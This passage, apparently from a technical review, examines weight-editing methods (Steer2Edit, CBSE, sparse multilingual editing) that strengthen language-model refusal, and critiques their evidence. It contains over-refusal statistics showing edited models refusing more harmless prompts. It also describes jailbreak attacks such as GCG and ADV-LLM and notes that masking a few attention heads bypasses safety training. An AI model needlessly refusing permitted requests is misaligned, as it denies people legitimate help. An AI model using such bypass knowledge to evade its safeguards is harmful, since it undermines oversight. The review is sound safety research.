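| Score g | Calculation | Strength λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.2)/0.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | below the threshold of 0.2 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −(0.3 − 0.2)/0.2 | −0.5 |

Combining the three parts gives ΔW = a·v̂v̂ᵀW, where a = λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖. This edit multiplies the component's output along v by 1 + a and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. Glass and colleagues apply the same amplification or partial removal to whole matrices, but here each component has its own strength a.

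The resulting shift depends on the input. For the earlier toy matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and with v = (0.6, 0.8) now standing for refusal, Wᵀv is (1.2, 0.8). Its length is 1.44, so a strength of λ = 1.5 gives a = 1.04. For the input (1, 1), the output along v rises from 2 to 4.08. For (2, −3), it stays at zero. For (−1, −1), where the component's output already pointed away from refusal, it goes from −2 to −4.08. A hook that adds a fixed vector would shift all three outputs by the same amount.

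On average, though, every edit moves a component's output towards v, because λ has the same sign as the average alignment. A component with a positive score usually writes towards v, and the edit amplifies that output. A component with a negative score usually writes against v, and the edit weakens or reverses that output. For example, if a neuron's activation is usually positive and its column has length 1 and a score of −0.3, the column's projection onto v starts at −0.3, and λ = −0.5 changes it to +0.2.

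### Results on three behaviours

Sun and colleagues tested two models for each behaviour and compared the edit with three kinds of steering. RepEngineering adds the block vectors to every block's output in every layer. CAA adds a single vector to the residual stream a third of the way up the model, and ODESteer makes an adaptive change at the same layer. The last column shows the average gain over the strongest of these baselines at matched utility.

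| Behaviour | Models | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | refusals of harmful requests under attack | 17.2% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-2-2B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | preference for a true answer over a false one | 9.8% |
| Reasoning length | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | tokens of reasoning | 12.2% |

The safety test uses jailbreaks, which are harmful requests with added text meant to make the model comply. GCG searches for that text using the model's gradients, while ADV-LLM, a stronger attack, trains a language model to write it. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the edit raised the average refusal rate from 49.9% to 88.2%. Utility, the mean score on mathematics, programming and commonsense questions, fell by about a fifth, from 35.5% to 28.0%. On Mistral, CAA's trade-off between refusal and utility was close to the edit's.

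The truthfulness scores are less impressive when compared with random guessing, which would score about 50% on a choice between one true and one false answer. Editing raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 40.3% to 53.1% and lowered its utility from 65.8% to 62.7%. When a different model labelled the example answers, the truthfulness score was 50.6%. In one ablation, an edited Llama-3 scored zero on every utility test but 57.95% for truthfulness, higher than the successful edit, so breaking a model can improve its score, as in the centring test for toxicity. The successful edit reduced utility only slightly, which is evidence against that explanation for the main result. But a score of 53.1% could still mean that the model lost a bias towards common misconceptions without learning to recognise the truth.

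The edit shortened Qwen3's reasoning on the MATH-500 problems from 6,675 tokens to about 4,000, and the model still got about 90% of them right. Accuracy fell more on harder questions. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the edited model used 5,299 tokens and scored 44.4%. A variant of the edit with a different input direction shortened the reasoning less, to 8,780 tokens, and scored 67.5%.

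### Over-refusal, larger models and other baselines

A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing almost everything, so Sun and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts that cautious models often refuse. The unedited model refused 60.1% of them and the edited model refused 66.4%. With global steering, the model refused 65.8% of the harmless prompts, at a strength that raised refusals under attack to only 60.5%. The edit is more precise than global steering, but a model that refuses two thirds of these prompts is still hard to use.

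On Llama-2-70B-Chat, the edit raised refusals from 66.6% to 97.0%, but utility fell from 51.8% to 35.7% and the school mathematics score from 48.3% to 26.9%. Steering at a moderate strength raised refusals to 78.9% with a utility of 48.1%, which a developer might reasonably prefer. The edit worked much better on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where refusals rose from 73.9% to 98.2% and utility on text tasks fell only from 76.6% to 76.0%. Steering raised refusals to 85.4% at the same utility. The loss of capability from the edit therefore varies greatly between models, and size alone does not explain it.

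Sun and colleagues also compared the edit with fine-tuning. Updating all the weights made the models refuse more but often ruined their utility, especially Mistral's. LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to each matrix, had almost no effect at rank one. These baselines are weak because they were trained only on the positive examples, which for safety are all refusals. Training only on refusals teaches a model to refuse everything. Steer2Edit also used helpful answers to harmless requests, which it needs to compute v, so a fairer comparison would have fine-tuned on both sets.

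AlphaEdit also had little effect. It edits one MLP matrix and restricts the change so that inputs from a chosen set of harmless prompts give nearly the same output as before. Refusals on Llama-2-7B-Chat went from 49.9% to 50.3%, and truthfulness on Llama-3 went from 40.3% to 39.9%. Editing weights therefore doesn't automatically work better than using a hook, though AlphaEdit was unlikely to change a general behaviour because it was designed to change single facts and edits only one layer.

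### Weights or selectivity

Steer2Edit replaces a matrix W with (I + a·v̂v̂ᵀ)W, so linear hooks on the same heads and neurons would give the same answers apart from rounding. Sun and colleagues present the results as a case for edits over hooks, but saving the change in the weights cannot by itself explain any gain in safety or utility. Any gain must come from which components the method changes, how strongly it changes them, and how the shift varies with the input. The main baselines differ from Steer2Edit in all three.

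Other experiments suggest that the form of a change matters less than its location. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, trained weight updates, LoRA additions and steering vectors at the same layer of two models, then varied their strength. All three gave similar curves. As the strength grew, the model moved further towards the target concept and became less coherent. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, trained hooks on the residual stream came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy. *First-Order Steering* (2026) converts learned weight changes into steering vectors, the reverse of what Steer2Edit does, and reports more accurate control than existing steering methods.

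The fairest comparison in the Steer2Edit paper is with two hooks that also select their targets. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) trains a small classifier on each attention head, picks the heads whose outputs best separate good from bad responses, and adds a fixed vector to each. AUSteer, from *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), selects single dimensions of a block's activation and multiplies their values by a constant. Sun and colleagues ran both on Llama-2-7B-Chat and reported two settings for each, one with the most refusals and one with a better balance.

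| Method | Refusals under attack (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| ITI, most refusals | 81.8 | 9.0 |
| ITI, balanced | 70.5 | 27.2 |
| AUSteer, most refusals | 87.5 | 16.0 |
| AUSteer, balanced | 77.2 | 30.2 |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2 | 28.0 |

Steer2Edit still beats ITI by 17.7 points at nearly the same utility, so restricting the intervention to selected heads isn't enough to reproduce its results. The balanced AUSteer setting refuses 11 points less often than Steer2Edit but keeps 2.2 points more utility, which makes the gap between them harder to judge.

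The comparison with AUSteer is a weak test of hooks against edits, because a developer could also save AUSteer's changes as a standard checkpoint. Multiplying one activation by a constant has the same effect as multiplying a row or column of a neighbouring matrix by that constant. AUSteer's shift also grows with the activation, as Steer2Edit's does, whereas ITI adds the same vector to every input. AUSteer's better result than ITI's fits the idea that input dependence helps, but the two methods also differ in what they target and how they choose it.

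Sun and colleagues also tuned the methods unevenly. They tried 16 settings for ITI and 32 for AUSteer, but 125 combinations of three parameters for Steer2Edit, followed by a finer search. The AUSteer they describe multiplies every selected activation by the same factor, whereas Feng and colleagues' original method uses larger factors for more informative dimensions and reduces those that tend to be lower on good examples. Some of the 11 points may come from these differences. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not isolate the effect of the form of intervention because each method selects its own components.

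Experiments that keep the form of the change fixed give better evidence for selectivity. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) uses the same kind of vector to steer models away from insecure code, either at a few heads or across the whole residual stream at one layer. For one class of weakness, CWE-094, the reduction was 31.4% when steering the heads and 17.7% when steering the layer. Feng and colleagues steered one head of Llama-2-7B-Chat on yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model got 70.5% right, the better of two methods for steering whole blocks got 73.7%, and steering a single dimension got 74.5%. That dimension was the best of about 32 they tried, so its score is probably inflated. However, adding two harmful dimensions to four helpful ones lowered accuracy, which also supports selectivity.

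Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on their own method. They set α to zero, which removes the threshold and so edits every component. In the worked example, the strengths change from 1.5, 0 and −0.5 to 1.25, 0.25 and −0.75. On Llama-2 this left almost no refusals, and the product of target score and utility, averaged over the three behaviours, fell from 0.427 to 0.076. Both versions edit weights, so the form of intervention cannot explain the difference, but the larger total change from editing every component may explain part of it. On Gemma-2-2B, however, the unselective edit did slightly better than the selective one on both truthfulness and utility.

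Another part of the gain may come from varying the steering direction with the input. For truthfulness, this benefit is smaller than the drop in combined score that Zhu and Khalili measured when they held their direction fixed, because a plain difference of means, also a fixed vector, scored 18.8, only 1.6 points below the full method. On sycophancy, the varying direction did better, reducing the measured preference for sycophantic answers by 0.078, compared with 0.040 for CAA.

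To separate these factors, an experimenter could keep the heads and neurons that Steer2Edit edits but replace each shift with a fixed vector of the same average size. This would show how much it matters that the shift depends on the input. Shuffling the strengths among heads in the same layer would show how much the selection matters.

### Whether the edited components are responsible

Sun and colleagues plot the strength of every edit, and the pattern differs clearly between behaviours. The safety edits fall on a small number of attention heads, mostly in later layers, and barely change the MLP neurons. Sun and colleagues found that truthfulness also depends on a few heads, but in both early and late layers, and that most of the truthfulness edits to Gemma are negative. Shortening the model's reasoning involves edits to many neurons throughout the network. They conclude that the method reveals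 "genuine, setting-dependent circuit structure".

They support this by editing only one kind of component at a time. Editing heads alone achieved most of the gain in safety, while editing neurons alone achieved little and damaged utility sooner. The reverse was true for reasoning length. These results are evidence of where this kind of edit works, but not of where the unedited model produces the behaviour.

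Part of the contrast also comes from the thresholds. For a neuron, the size of g is the cosine between its column and v, which is typically about 0.02 for a random column in a stream of several thousand dimensions. In the final search for Llama-2 safety edits, a neuron needed a score of at least 0.245 to receive any edit. In the search for Qwen3 reasoning edits, the threshold ranged from about 0.03 to 0.16. Lower thresholds make a dense map much more likely. The contrast is not arbitrary, because the search selected the lower thresholds for shortening reasoning most effectively, but the number of coloured cells in a plot is not a count of the neurons involved.

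A component can have a high score without having helped to create v. The steering vector is a difference between two averages, so a head contributes to it only if the head's average output differs between refusals and helpful answers. The score g uses the head's overall average instead. If a head writes (3, 4) to the stream in every response, it contributes nothing to the difference. But its output points exactly along v = (0.6, 0.8), so g is 1, and with the parameters above its strength is 4, the maximum.

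The score also ignores size. A head whose average output is (0.03, 0.04) gets a score of 1, while one whose average output is (5, 0) gets 0.6 despite contributing 60 times as much along v. This normalisation seems useful for editing, because the edits broke the models when Sun and colleagues replaced g with the raw amount along v. However, the raw amounts vary widely between layers, and the formula makes larger edits for larger scores, so the failure may come from oversized edits rather than a bad ranking. The raw difference between refusals and helpful answers would be a more natural measure of responsibility than g.

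Even a head that distinguishes the two kinds of response may have the opposite effect from the one its direction suggests. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, steered single heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. In one Qwen head, a vector separated wealth-seeking answers from others with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding that vector made the model's answers less wealth-seeking, and the effect grew steadily with steering strength. They found such inverted heads for all five concepts they tested, in all three models.

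Torop and colleagues also found a way to predict the inversion. They steered one head and checked whether later heads responded as if the concept were present or absent. This correctly identified the direction of the effect for 82% of 90 selected heads. Reversing the sign for heads that failed the check improved ITI in 27 of 30 experiments. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which traces how refusal steering works in Gemma 2 2B, offers a possible reason for the inversion: a vector that represents a concept well in some heads may force others to represent its opposite.

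Steer2Edit moves every edited component's average output towards v, so it depends on the assumption these heads violate. However, Torop and colleagues tested a different intervention, adding a separate constant vector for each head, and nobody has yet counted how many of Steer2Edit's edits push the wrong way. Steer2Edit's good overall results mean that its helpful edits outweigh any harmful ones. The check used by Torop and colleagues needs only ordinary runs of the model, so an editor could apply it before choosing the sign of each edit.

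The choice of heads matters as well as the sign. In the insecure-code experiments, the same safety direction worked much better at heads chosen by their measured effect on the output than at heads chosen by how well a classifier could detect safety from them. At moderate strengths, steering the second group disturbed components that promote vulnerable code but did not suppress them.

*ThinkEdit* (2025), an earlier paper by three of Steer2Edit's four authors, traces overly short reasoning to particular attention heads and removes the responsible direction from their output. Steer2Edit instead finds that attention plays only a minor part in reasoning length. The two findings may be compatible, because ThinkEdit lengthens reasoning, Steer2Edit shortens it, and the models differ. But if editing a few heads can control the length in one case and editing thousands of neurons can in another, the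 location of a successful edit is weak evidence of where the behaviour comes from.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) tests a similar score causally. It ranks heads by how far their outputs project onto a refusal direction, then masks the top-ranked heads while the model runs. Masking a small number was enough to bypass the model's safety training. This score can therefore pick out heads that matter, but the masking was needed to show it. Sun and colleagues report no equivalent test, such as deleting the highest-scoring heads from the unedited model and comparing the loss of refusals with the loss from deleting random heads in the same layers.

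## Strengthening refusal by changing selected heads and neurons

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, do compare deleting the selected components with deleting random ones. They also claim a more specific mechanism than Steer2Edit does, a circuit in which some attention heads respond to the harmful part of a request, MLP neurons carry and strengthen that signal, and other heads turn it into a refusal. Their edit, circuit-based safety editing (CBSE), multiplies the output weights of all these components by constants and saves the result as a standard checkpoint.

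### Finding and scaling the components

The method starts from 51 pairs of nearly identical prompts, such as a request for instructions to make a bomb and the same request with "model" in place of "bomb".

Harm-detection heads are those whose attention shifts towards the harmful word. For each head, Chu and colleagues measure the attention from the last token of the prompt to "bomb", subtract the attention to "model", and average the difference over the pairs. If a head puts 0.30 of its attention on "bomb" and 0.05 on "model", that pair contributes 0.25.

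The scores for refusal heads and safety neurons come from the model's responses. The model usually refuses the harmful prompt and answers the neutral one. At each layer, the refusal direction d is the average residual stream of the refusals minus that of the answers. A head's score is the average of oᵀd over the harmful prompts, where o is the head's average output while the model responds to a prompt. A neuron's score uses the same formula, with o as the neuron's column multiplied by its average activation.

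CBSE then doubles the output weights of the top 3% of heads of each kind and multiplies the columns of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads and about 459,000 neurons, so this changes about 31 heads of each kind and 4,600 neurons.

Steer2Edit changes a component's output only along the steering vector, whereas CBSE scales the whole output, so anything else that a refusal head writes also doubles. Both methods' scores share a weakness, because they rank a head that writes along d in every response, helpful or not, as a refusal head.

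Chu and colleagues scaled the groups separately and together to see how much each contributes. Each cell below gives the safety rate under two attacks from the Steer2Edit tests, GCG first and then ADV-LLM. The safety rate is the percentage of harmful requests for which Llama Guard, an automated classifier, judged the response safe.

| Components scaled | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Guanaco 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
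|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 / 14 | 55 / 10 | 40 / 9 | 6 / 10 | 27 / 3 | 53 / 8 |
| Detection heads | 97 / 37 | 68 / 79 | 79 / 26 | 8 / 17 | 52 / 4 | 91 / 50 |
| Refusal heads | 92 / 54 | 75 / 57 | 65 / 16 | 18 / 26 | 46 / 4 | 88 / 15 |
| Safety neurons | 96 / 23 | 70 / 44 | 66 / 12 | 22 / 44 | 88 / 41 | 91 / 42 |
| Both kinds of head | 99 / 89 | 87 / 92 | 86 / 48 | 30 / 41 | 56 / 12 | 93 / 19 |
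| All three | 97 / 27 | 95 / 99 | 87 / 68 | 45 / 71 | 89 / 43 | 100 / 29 |

Scaling all three groups gave the best results on four models, but it made Llama 3 much less safe. Adding the safety neurons cut its safety rate under ADV-LLM from 89% to 27%, and from 100% to 91% without an attack. The neurons helped on their own, so the combination seems to have changed the model too much. On Qwen3, scaling only the detection heads worked better against ADV-LLM than any combination.

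Larger factors often gave worse results. With both kinds of head scaled on Qwen3, raising the detection factor from 2 to 3 cut the safety rate under GCG from 94% to 59% and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 70.3% to 43.5%. Damage to the model therefore seems to lower this safety rate, whereas it improved the toxicity score in the centring test for ProFS. So general damage probably doesn't explain CBSE's gains, but it could plausibly explain a fall in safety after components are deleted.

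### Ablation and activation patching

To test the proposed chain, Chu and colleagues set the outputs of up to 5% of heads to zero, starting with the strongest detection heads, and measured how much the refusal heads still wrote along the refusal direction. The amount fell steeply, but it barely changed when they zeroed the same number of random heads, averaged over ten draws. When they repeated the experiment on up to 3% of neurons, zeroing safety neurons caused an even steeper fall, while zeroing random neurons again caused almost no change.

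These random draws match the number of components but not the size of the intervention. A neuron's score depends partly on the size of its output, so deleting the top 1% probably removes far more from the residual stream than deleting a random 1%. Random neurons with equally large outputs would have been a fairer control.

The experiment also measures an internal quantity, not whether the model refuses. Chu and colleagues tested behaviour separately by deleting the top components of the whole circuit and applying the GCG attack. Deleting 1% cut Llama 3's safety rate from 75% to 2%, and deleting 5% cut Mistral's from 51% to zero. They report no control with random deletions, which this test needs because general damage to the model could also have lowered the rate.

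Even a well-controlled ablation doesn't show where the refusal heads get their information about harm. Suppose an earlier component recognises harmful requests and sends a signal of 3 directly to the refusal heads. It also changes where the detection heads attend, but they send the refusal heads a signal of 2 whatever the prompt. The refusal heads then write 5 on a harmful prompt and 2 on a neutral one. Zeroing the detection heads lowers the 5 to 3 even though they passed on nothing about harm, so the drop could be mistaken for evidence of the chain. The detection heads' attention and the refusal heads' output both depend on harm only because the earlier component affects both.

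Activation patching can distinguish these cases. Chu and colleagues ran both prompts of a pair and swapped only the detection heads' outputs between the runs. In the example, these heads supply 2 in both runs, so the refusal heads still write 5 after the swap. If the signal of 3 had travelled through the detection heads, the swap would have lowered the 5 to 2. Everything upstream keeps its original value during the swap, so a shared upstream cause cannot change the refusal heads' output.

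The table gives the share of the gap between the harmful and neutral runs that each swap closed.

| Swap | Llama 3 | Llama 2 | Mistral | Guanaco | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral output into harmful run (%) | 0.7 | 30.3 | 34.6 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 19.5 |
| Harmful output into neutral run (%) | 18.2 | 65.5 | 70.6 | 39.4 | 51.5 | 59.8 |

If Llama 2's refusal heads wrote 10 on a harmful prompt and 4 on a neutral one, the swaps would move the 10 to about 8.2 and the 4 to about 7.9. The two percentages would be equal if the detection heads' effect simply added to everything else. Their difference suggests that harmful prompts also reach the refusal heads by other routes, which keep most of the signal going when the detection heads' part is missing. (Later layers may also compensate, as they can after an ablation.)

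This is good evidence that information about harm passes through the detection heads in five of the models. It is weaker evidence that these heads pass on more of it than other heads do. They were the heads that attended most to the word that differs, but other heads that attend to that word might pass on a similar amount. Patching some of those other heads would have been a useful control.

On Llama 3, the edit worked even though patching showed almost none of the pathway that is supposed to explain its effect. Doubling the model's detection heads raised its safety rate under GCG from 72% to 97%, a larger gain than on Llama 2, where the pathway was clear.

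### The saved edit

For the permanent edit, Chu and colleagues saved the best combination for each model as a checkpoint and generated new GCG attacks against the edited weights. The accuracy loss below is the average over four standard tests, in percentage points. Over-refusal is the share of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts that the model refused, all of which are harmless but resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Safety rate (%) | Accuracy loss | Perplexity | Over-refusal (%) |
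|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77 → 98 | 1.5 | 10.05 → 10.85 | 38.8 → 45.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53 → 87 | 2.8 | 11.62 → 18.35 | 69.4 → 64.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 → 62 | 2.0 | 9.90 → 10.90 | 31.6 → 48.3 |
| Guanaco 7B | 10 → 18 | 0.2 | 10.51 → 11.70 | 19.7 → 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30 → 70 | 4.1 | 9.41 → 13.00 | 18.8 → 28.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53 → 89 | 1.6 | 13.07 → 15.94 | 26.1 → 35.9 |
| Average | 43.2 → 70.7 | 2.0 | 10.8 → 13.5 | 34.1 → 41.3 |

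These averages differ slightly from those in the paper's introduction, which gives an edited safety rate of 69.7% and an accuracy loss of 1.7 points. The difference in safety comes from Qwen3, which scores 89% in one table and 83% in another. The paper's accuracy figures average to a loss of 2.0 points. It is also unclear which checkpoint the accuracy tests used. Llama 3's best combination leaves out the neurons, but its reported MMLU score of 63.12 is the same as the score given elsewhere for the version that includes them. The version without them scored 63.34, so the discrepancy hardly affects the result.

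The average loss was small, but some individual losses were larger. Qwen2.5's score on PIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday physical tasks, fell from 79.2% to 71.6%. Llama 2's perplexity rose by 58%, which is more than the paper's description of "modest" suggests.

The new attacks reduced the benefit considerably. The best combinations had an average safety rate of 85.8% against attack text prepared for the unedited models, about 15 points higher than in the table above. With the new attacks, Mistral's safety rate fell from 87% to 62% and Guanaco's from 45% to 18%. Results also varied between attacks. Under PAIR, another attack, the edit raised Qwen3's safety rate from 48% to 94% but Qwen2.5's only from 4% to 20%.

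A human annotator checked 100 responses without knowing which models had produced them, and rated 68% of the original models' responses and 94% of the edited models' as safe. Llama Guard's figures for the same responses were 63% and 78%. But the annotator's instructions counted incoherent and off-topic text as safe, so the 94% may include broken answers. It would help to know how many of the safe responses were refusals.

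### Over-refusal

Five of the six models refused harmless but alarming-sounding prompts more often after editing. Mistral's refusal rate on these prompts rose from 31.6% to 48.3%, and the average excluding Llama 2 rose from 27.0% to 36.7%. Chu and colleagues call the changes "marginal", which seems to understate them.

They suggest that CBSE sharpens the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, and Llama 2's improvement from 69.4% to 64.2% is consistent with this. But they counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and Llama 2 is also the model whose perplexity rose most, so some of its apparent improvement could come from a change in wording.

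Other ways of strengthening refusal also make models refuse more harmless prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models along several directions associated with refusal and finds that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together. Some directions are more selective than others at moderate steering strengths, but the differences nearly vanish at high strengths. When Sun and colleagues increased the strength of global steering on Llama 2, refusals under attack rose from 54.7% to 80.1% and refusals of harmless prompts from 63.1% to 76.0%.

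A method can therefore look safer just because it was applied more strongly. To avoid this, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, tune each method to refuse a similar share of harmful prompts before comparing refusals of harmless ones. Their method edits only selected MLP neurons, using weight changes learned by fine-tuning two copies of the model. On prompts about crime, global steering made Gemma 3 4B refuse 90.2% of harmful requests and 68.0% of harmless ones. With the selective edit, it refused 90.8% of harmful requests and 2.8% of harmless ones. CBSE has no such comparison, so it is unclear whether its over-refusal is high or low for the safety it gains.

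The measured over-refusal rate also depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. The unedited models in Kasliwal and colleagues' tests refused about 1% of the harmless prompts, whereas those in the CBSE tests refused between 19% and 69% of theirs. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an over-refusal rate of 0.9% after training selected safety neurons, but its test prompts are reasoning questions from the same dataset as the harmless examples used in training. The low rate on these easy questions is not evidence that the model handles borderline ones well.

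### Would other components have worked?

An experimenter could test whether CBSE's gains depend on the components it selects by doubling the outputs of random heads, multiplying random neurons' columns by 1.5, and counting refusals. Chu and colleagues report no such test. The random control in their ablation shows that deleting arbitrary heads has little effect on the refusal heads. Amplifying arbitrary heads may well have little effect too, but the control doesn't show this.

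An appendix on "component specificity" tests which inputs activate the selected heads. On three models, the detection heads' signal was about three to four times as strong on harmful prompts as on harmless ones written to look harmful. Difficult mathematics questions produced an even weaker signal, so these heads do not just respond to difficulty. The refusal heads were less selective, with a signal 1.6 to 2.7 times as strong on harmful prompts as on the harmless lookalikes. These results support the names given to the heads, but they don't show whether scaling other heads would also make the model refuse.

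The closest available control comes from Kasliwal and colleagues, who rank neurons by their estimated effect on refusal and normally edit the highest-ranked ones. They also edited the same number of neurons from the bottom of the ranking, with the same training and strength. The figures below are averages over five categories of request.

| Model | Prompts refused (%) | Unedited | Bottom-ranked neurons | Top-ranked neurons |
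|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful | 25.8 | 44.7 | 65.0 |
| | Harmless | 1.2 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Harmful | 22.6 | 65.4 | 69.0 |
| | Harmless | 0.4 | 8.2 | 5.6 |

Editing the neurons ranked least relevant produced about half of the gain on Llama and more than nine tenths of it on Gemma. Kasliwal and colleagues treat the experiment as confirming their ranking, and editing the top-ranked neurons did work better on Llama. However, editing the bottom-ranked neurons there hardly increased refusals of harmless prompts, so a stronger edit might have narrowed the gap. On Gemma, the ranking mattered mainly for selectivity.

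These edits come from training, which can give a neuron a new function. Scaling can only amplify what a component already does, so random components would probably do worse under CBSE than the bottom-ranked neurons did here.

### Carrying refusal from English to other languages

Models usually get most of their safety training in English and refuse less reliably in languages with little training data. On 313 harmful requests, the unedited Llama-3.2-1B gave 6 unsafe answers in English and 179 in Bengali. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) compute a weight edit that makes safety neurons respond to harmful requests in other languages as they do in English.

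Liang and colleagues first compare each neuron's activations on harmful and harmless prompts in a given language. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its average activation rises on harmful prompts by an unusually large amount for its layer, or by a large amount relative to the neuron's own variation. Amplifying the English safety neurons reduced harmful answers in several languages, but the size of the reduction varied widely. They found that languages with less training data shared fewer safety neurons with English, and concluded that amplification alone could not be enough for those languages.

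CBSE changes how strongly a neuron writes to the stream. Sparse Weight Editing changes the neuron's incoming weights, which determine when it becomes active. For one layer, let each row of X_low be the layer's input for a harmful prompt in the weaker language, and let W hold the safety neurons' incoming weights. If Y contains the activations that these neurons have on the English versions, the gap to close is D = Y − X_lowW. The method looks for the change ΔW, of rank at most r, that minimises

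‖X_lowΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safeΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

where the rows of X_safe come from harmless prompts. The term with D rewards closing the gap, the term with X_safe penalises any effect on harmless prompts, and the last term keeps the edit small. The numbers γ and λ set the weight of the two penalties.

Without the limit on rank, this is ordinary ridge regression, and its solution is

M = Q⁻¹X_lowᵀD, where Q = X_lowᵀX_low + γX_safeᵀX_safe + λI

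To impose the limit, Liang and colleagues factor Q as RᵀR, keep the r largest singular values of RM, and multiply the result by R⁻¹. Truncating RM discards the parts that matter least to the objective. The computation needs no training, but it is approximate because it ignores the nonlinear function that turns a neuron's weighted input into its activation.

The utility term is a penalty, although the paper calls it a null-space constraint. A true constraint would force X_safeΔW to be zero. In a small example, a single neuron has a gap of 1 on the harmful input (1, 1), the harmless input is (1, 0), and λ = 1. With γ = 0, the solution is ΔW = (0.33, 0.33), which raises the neuron's response by 0.67 on the harmful input and by 0.33 on the harmless one. With γ = 9, the solution is ΔW = (0.05, 0.48), which raises the response by 0.52 on the harmful input and by only 0.05 on the harmless one.

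The penalty also works on a real model. When Liang and colleagues removed the harmless prompts from the calculation for Llama-3.2-1B, the share of unsafe answers barely changed (17.3% instead of 17.5%), but the score on MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, fell from 18.4% to 11.0%.

In tests on seven models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in eight languages, the edit reduced the overall rate of unsafe answers from 26.3% to 15.5%. On Qwen2.5-3B, the rate fell from 25.7% to 8.9% with the edit alone and to 2.4% when it was combined with MPO, a multilingual safety training method.

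The edit did not close the gap between languages. Across the seven models, unsafe answers fell by 57% in Chinese but by only 24% in Bengali, the least safe language before the edit. In Hebrew, both Llama models became slightly less safe: unsafe answers rose from 109 to 115 on the 1B model and from 39 to 46 on the 3B model. All the Qwen models improved in Hebrew, so the language alone doesn't explain the Llama results.

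Utility changed little in most cases, although Qwen2.5-3B lost 2.3 points on a multilingual version of MMLU. The stable MMLU score of Llama-3.2-1B is weak evidence of preserved utility, because the model started at 26.5% on questions with four options, where guessing would score about 25%. Liang and colleagues report no test of over-refusal, which is a serious omission for an edit that makes models refuse more.

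### Stable sets of safety neurons, but more than one

Liang and colleagues also replaced their safety neurons with neurons chosen by NeuroStrike, an earlier method. NeuroStrike trains a linear classifier to recognise harmful prompts from the activations, then picks the neurons with the largest positive weights in that classifier. They kept the rest of the calculation the same.

| Neurons edited in Llama-3.2-1B | Unsafe answers (%) | MGSM (%) | Multilingual MMLU (%) |
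|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 18.6 | 26.5 |
| Liang and colleagues' set | 17.5 | 18.4 | 27.2 |
| NeuroStrike's set | 14.9 | 17.7 | 27.1 |

The other set reduced unsafe answers slightly more. The difference is no larger than the one Liang and colleagues saw when they changed only the rank of the edit, so the two sets are best regarded as equally good. They present this similarity as a strength, because the method does not depend on one way of choosing neurons. But it also means success with the first set is no evidence that those neurons are *the* safety neurons of the model. The two sets may largely overlap, or the least-squares calculation may be able to get similar results from many different sets. Liang and colleagues report neither the overlap nor a result for random neurons, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

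Several papers support their choice of safety neurons by repeating the search and finding the same ones. Chu and colleagues repeated theirs on random 80% samples of the 51 prompt pairs. The Jaccard overlap between the resulting sets, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.72 to 0.91. But any two such samples share about four fifths of their pairs, so much of this agreement comes from the shared data.

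Behrouzi and colleagues offer a stronger test, using the same kind of classifier as NeuroStrike. The neurons they selected had an average overlap of 0.77 between random seeds and 0.90 between two sets of harmful prompts. The search is therefore fairly repeatable, but that does not show that the edit needs these particular neurons. Liang and colleagues' experiment shows that neurons chosen in another way can work about as well.

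Agreement is lower when the prompts vary more. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, ran existing search methods on ten datasets of harmful prompts. For a method that selects neurons, only 48% to 62% of the neurons found with at least one dataset were found with all ten.

That measure is much stricter than comparing two sets at a time. Suppose each of ten searches finds 100 neurons, of which 80 are found by every search and 20 are unique to that search. Any two sets overlap by 80/120, or 0.67, but all ten overlap by only 80/280, or 0.29. The results from Li and colleagues are therefore compatible with a large group of neurons that every search finds.

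More worryingly, the ten-way overlap dropped to between 0.14 and 0.19 when they removed the neurons that the same method selected for ordinary, harmless prompts. The neurons that the searches agree on must therefore include a disproportionate number that the model also uses for ordinary prompts. *Tripwire* (2026) similarly argues that earlier screening methods do not separate safety-specific neurons from generally important ones.

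In an early paper, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons whose activations changed most with safety training. Copying the activations of about 5% of neurons from the safety-trained model into the version without safety training reproduced over 90% of the safety gain, while copying those of the same number of random neurons in the same layers had no effect. The selected neurons overlapped by more than 95% across five training runs.

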